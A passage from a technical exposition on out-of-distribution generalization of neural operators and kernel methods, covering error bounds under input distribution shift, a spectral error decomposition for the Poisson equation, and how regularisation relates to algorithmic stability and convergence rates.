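Adcock and colleagues extend the theorem to solution operators by writing each input function as a series and treating its coefficients as the variables. Suppose the variance of the i-th coefficient shrinks as i^(−v) in training and only as i^(−u) in testing, so the test functions are rougher. If b_i = c·i^(−s), the error converges for s > 1 + (v − u)/2 and small enough c. The full bound also includes √n times the error in representing the output functions, so this representation must improve as the sample grows.

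The experiments tested Fourier neural operators, which process functions through their frequencies, on flow through porous rock and on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The networks learned from smooth inputs, and their errors on rougher ones kept falling as n grew. The errors fell even when the rock's permeability jumped between constant values, though slowly. For Navier–Stokes, the error kept falling while the Wasserstein distance stayed fixed. This is stronger evidence than the squared error being far below that distance, which means little by itself because the bound multiplies the distance by Lipschitz constants.

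These experiments support the idea more than they support the theorem, which uses specially constructed networks and training inputs with bounded coefficients. The theorem's networks also depend on the size of the test region, which the tested networks did not use.

For some linear equations, it is possible to see exactly how a shift changes the error. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, study the Poisson equation, whose exact solution divides the i-th frequency component of the input by a known eigenvalue μ_i. If the model multiplies it by h(μ_i) instead, the squared error in energy norm is

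Σ μ_i·(1/μ_i − h(μ_i))²·|input component i|².

A shift changes only the last factor. Suppose the factor before it is 0.0001 at low frequencies and 0.25 at high ones. Increasing the share of high frequencies from 1% to 50% raises the squared error from 0.0026 to 0.125. Dong and Cheng can compute this error without labels because they know the correct multiplier, 1/μ_i, which is unknown in most learning problems.

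### Regularisation, stability and rates

Regularisation can also make an algorithm stable. If predictions are bounded, the earlier bound for weighted kernel methods applies to weighted Tikhonov regularisation, so β is at most of order B/(λn). The factor 1/λ limits both how much noise is magnified and how much any one example can influence the result.

But a scheme can attain the optimal rates without being uniformly stable. A typical sample of 1,000 examples from the two-input problem contains 200 with input 2, which makes the weighted operator 3.4. If the labels are exactly 1.5x and λ is 3.4, spectral cut-off returns a slope of 1.5. Replacing one example of input 2 with one of input 1 lowers the operator to 3.384, which is below λ, so the slope drops to 0 and the squared error at input 2 jumps from 0 to 9. With a realistic λ, the eigenvalues near the cut-off are small and a smooth f\* has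 little weight in those directions, so the jump usually matters less. The rates rely on this smoothness, but β must hold for every possible sample.

The proofs of these rates compare the trained model with f\*. They never replace a training example with a fresh one or bound the gap between the target risk and the weighted empirical risk, so the rates are not stability bounds, even for Tikhonov regularisation. The rates can be much sharper than stability bounds if f\* is smooth. With a = 2, r = 1/2 and bounded predictions, β is of order 1/(λn) = n^(−3/5), while the excess target risk is of order n^(−4/5). For n = 10,000, β is about 0.004 and the excess risk about 0.0006, ignoring constants. If f\* is not smooth, the rate no longer applies, but the weighted stability bound remains valid, and a learner who knows w can compute it without knowing a or r.
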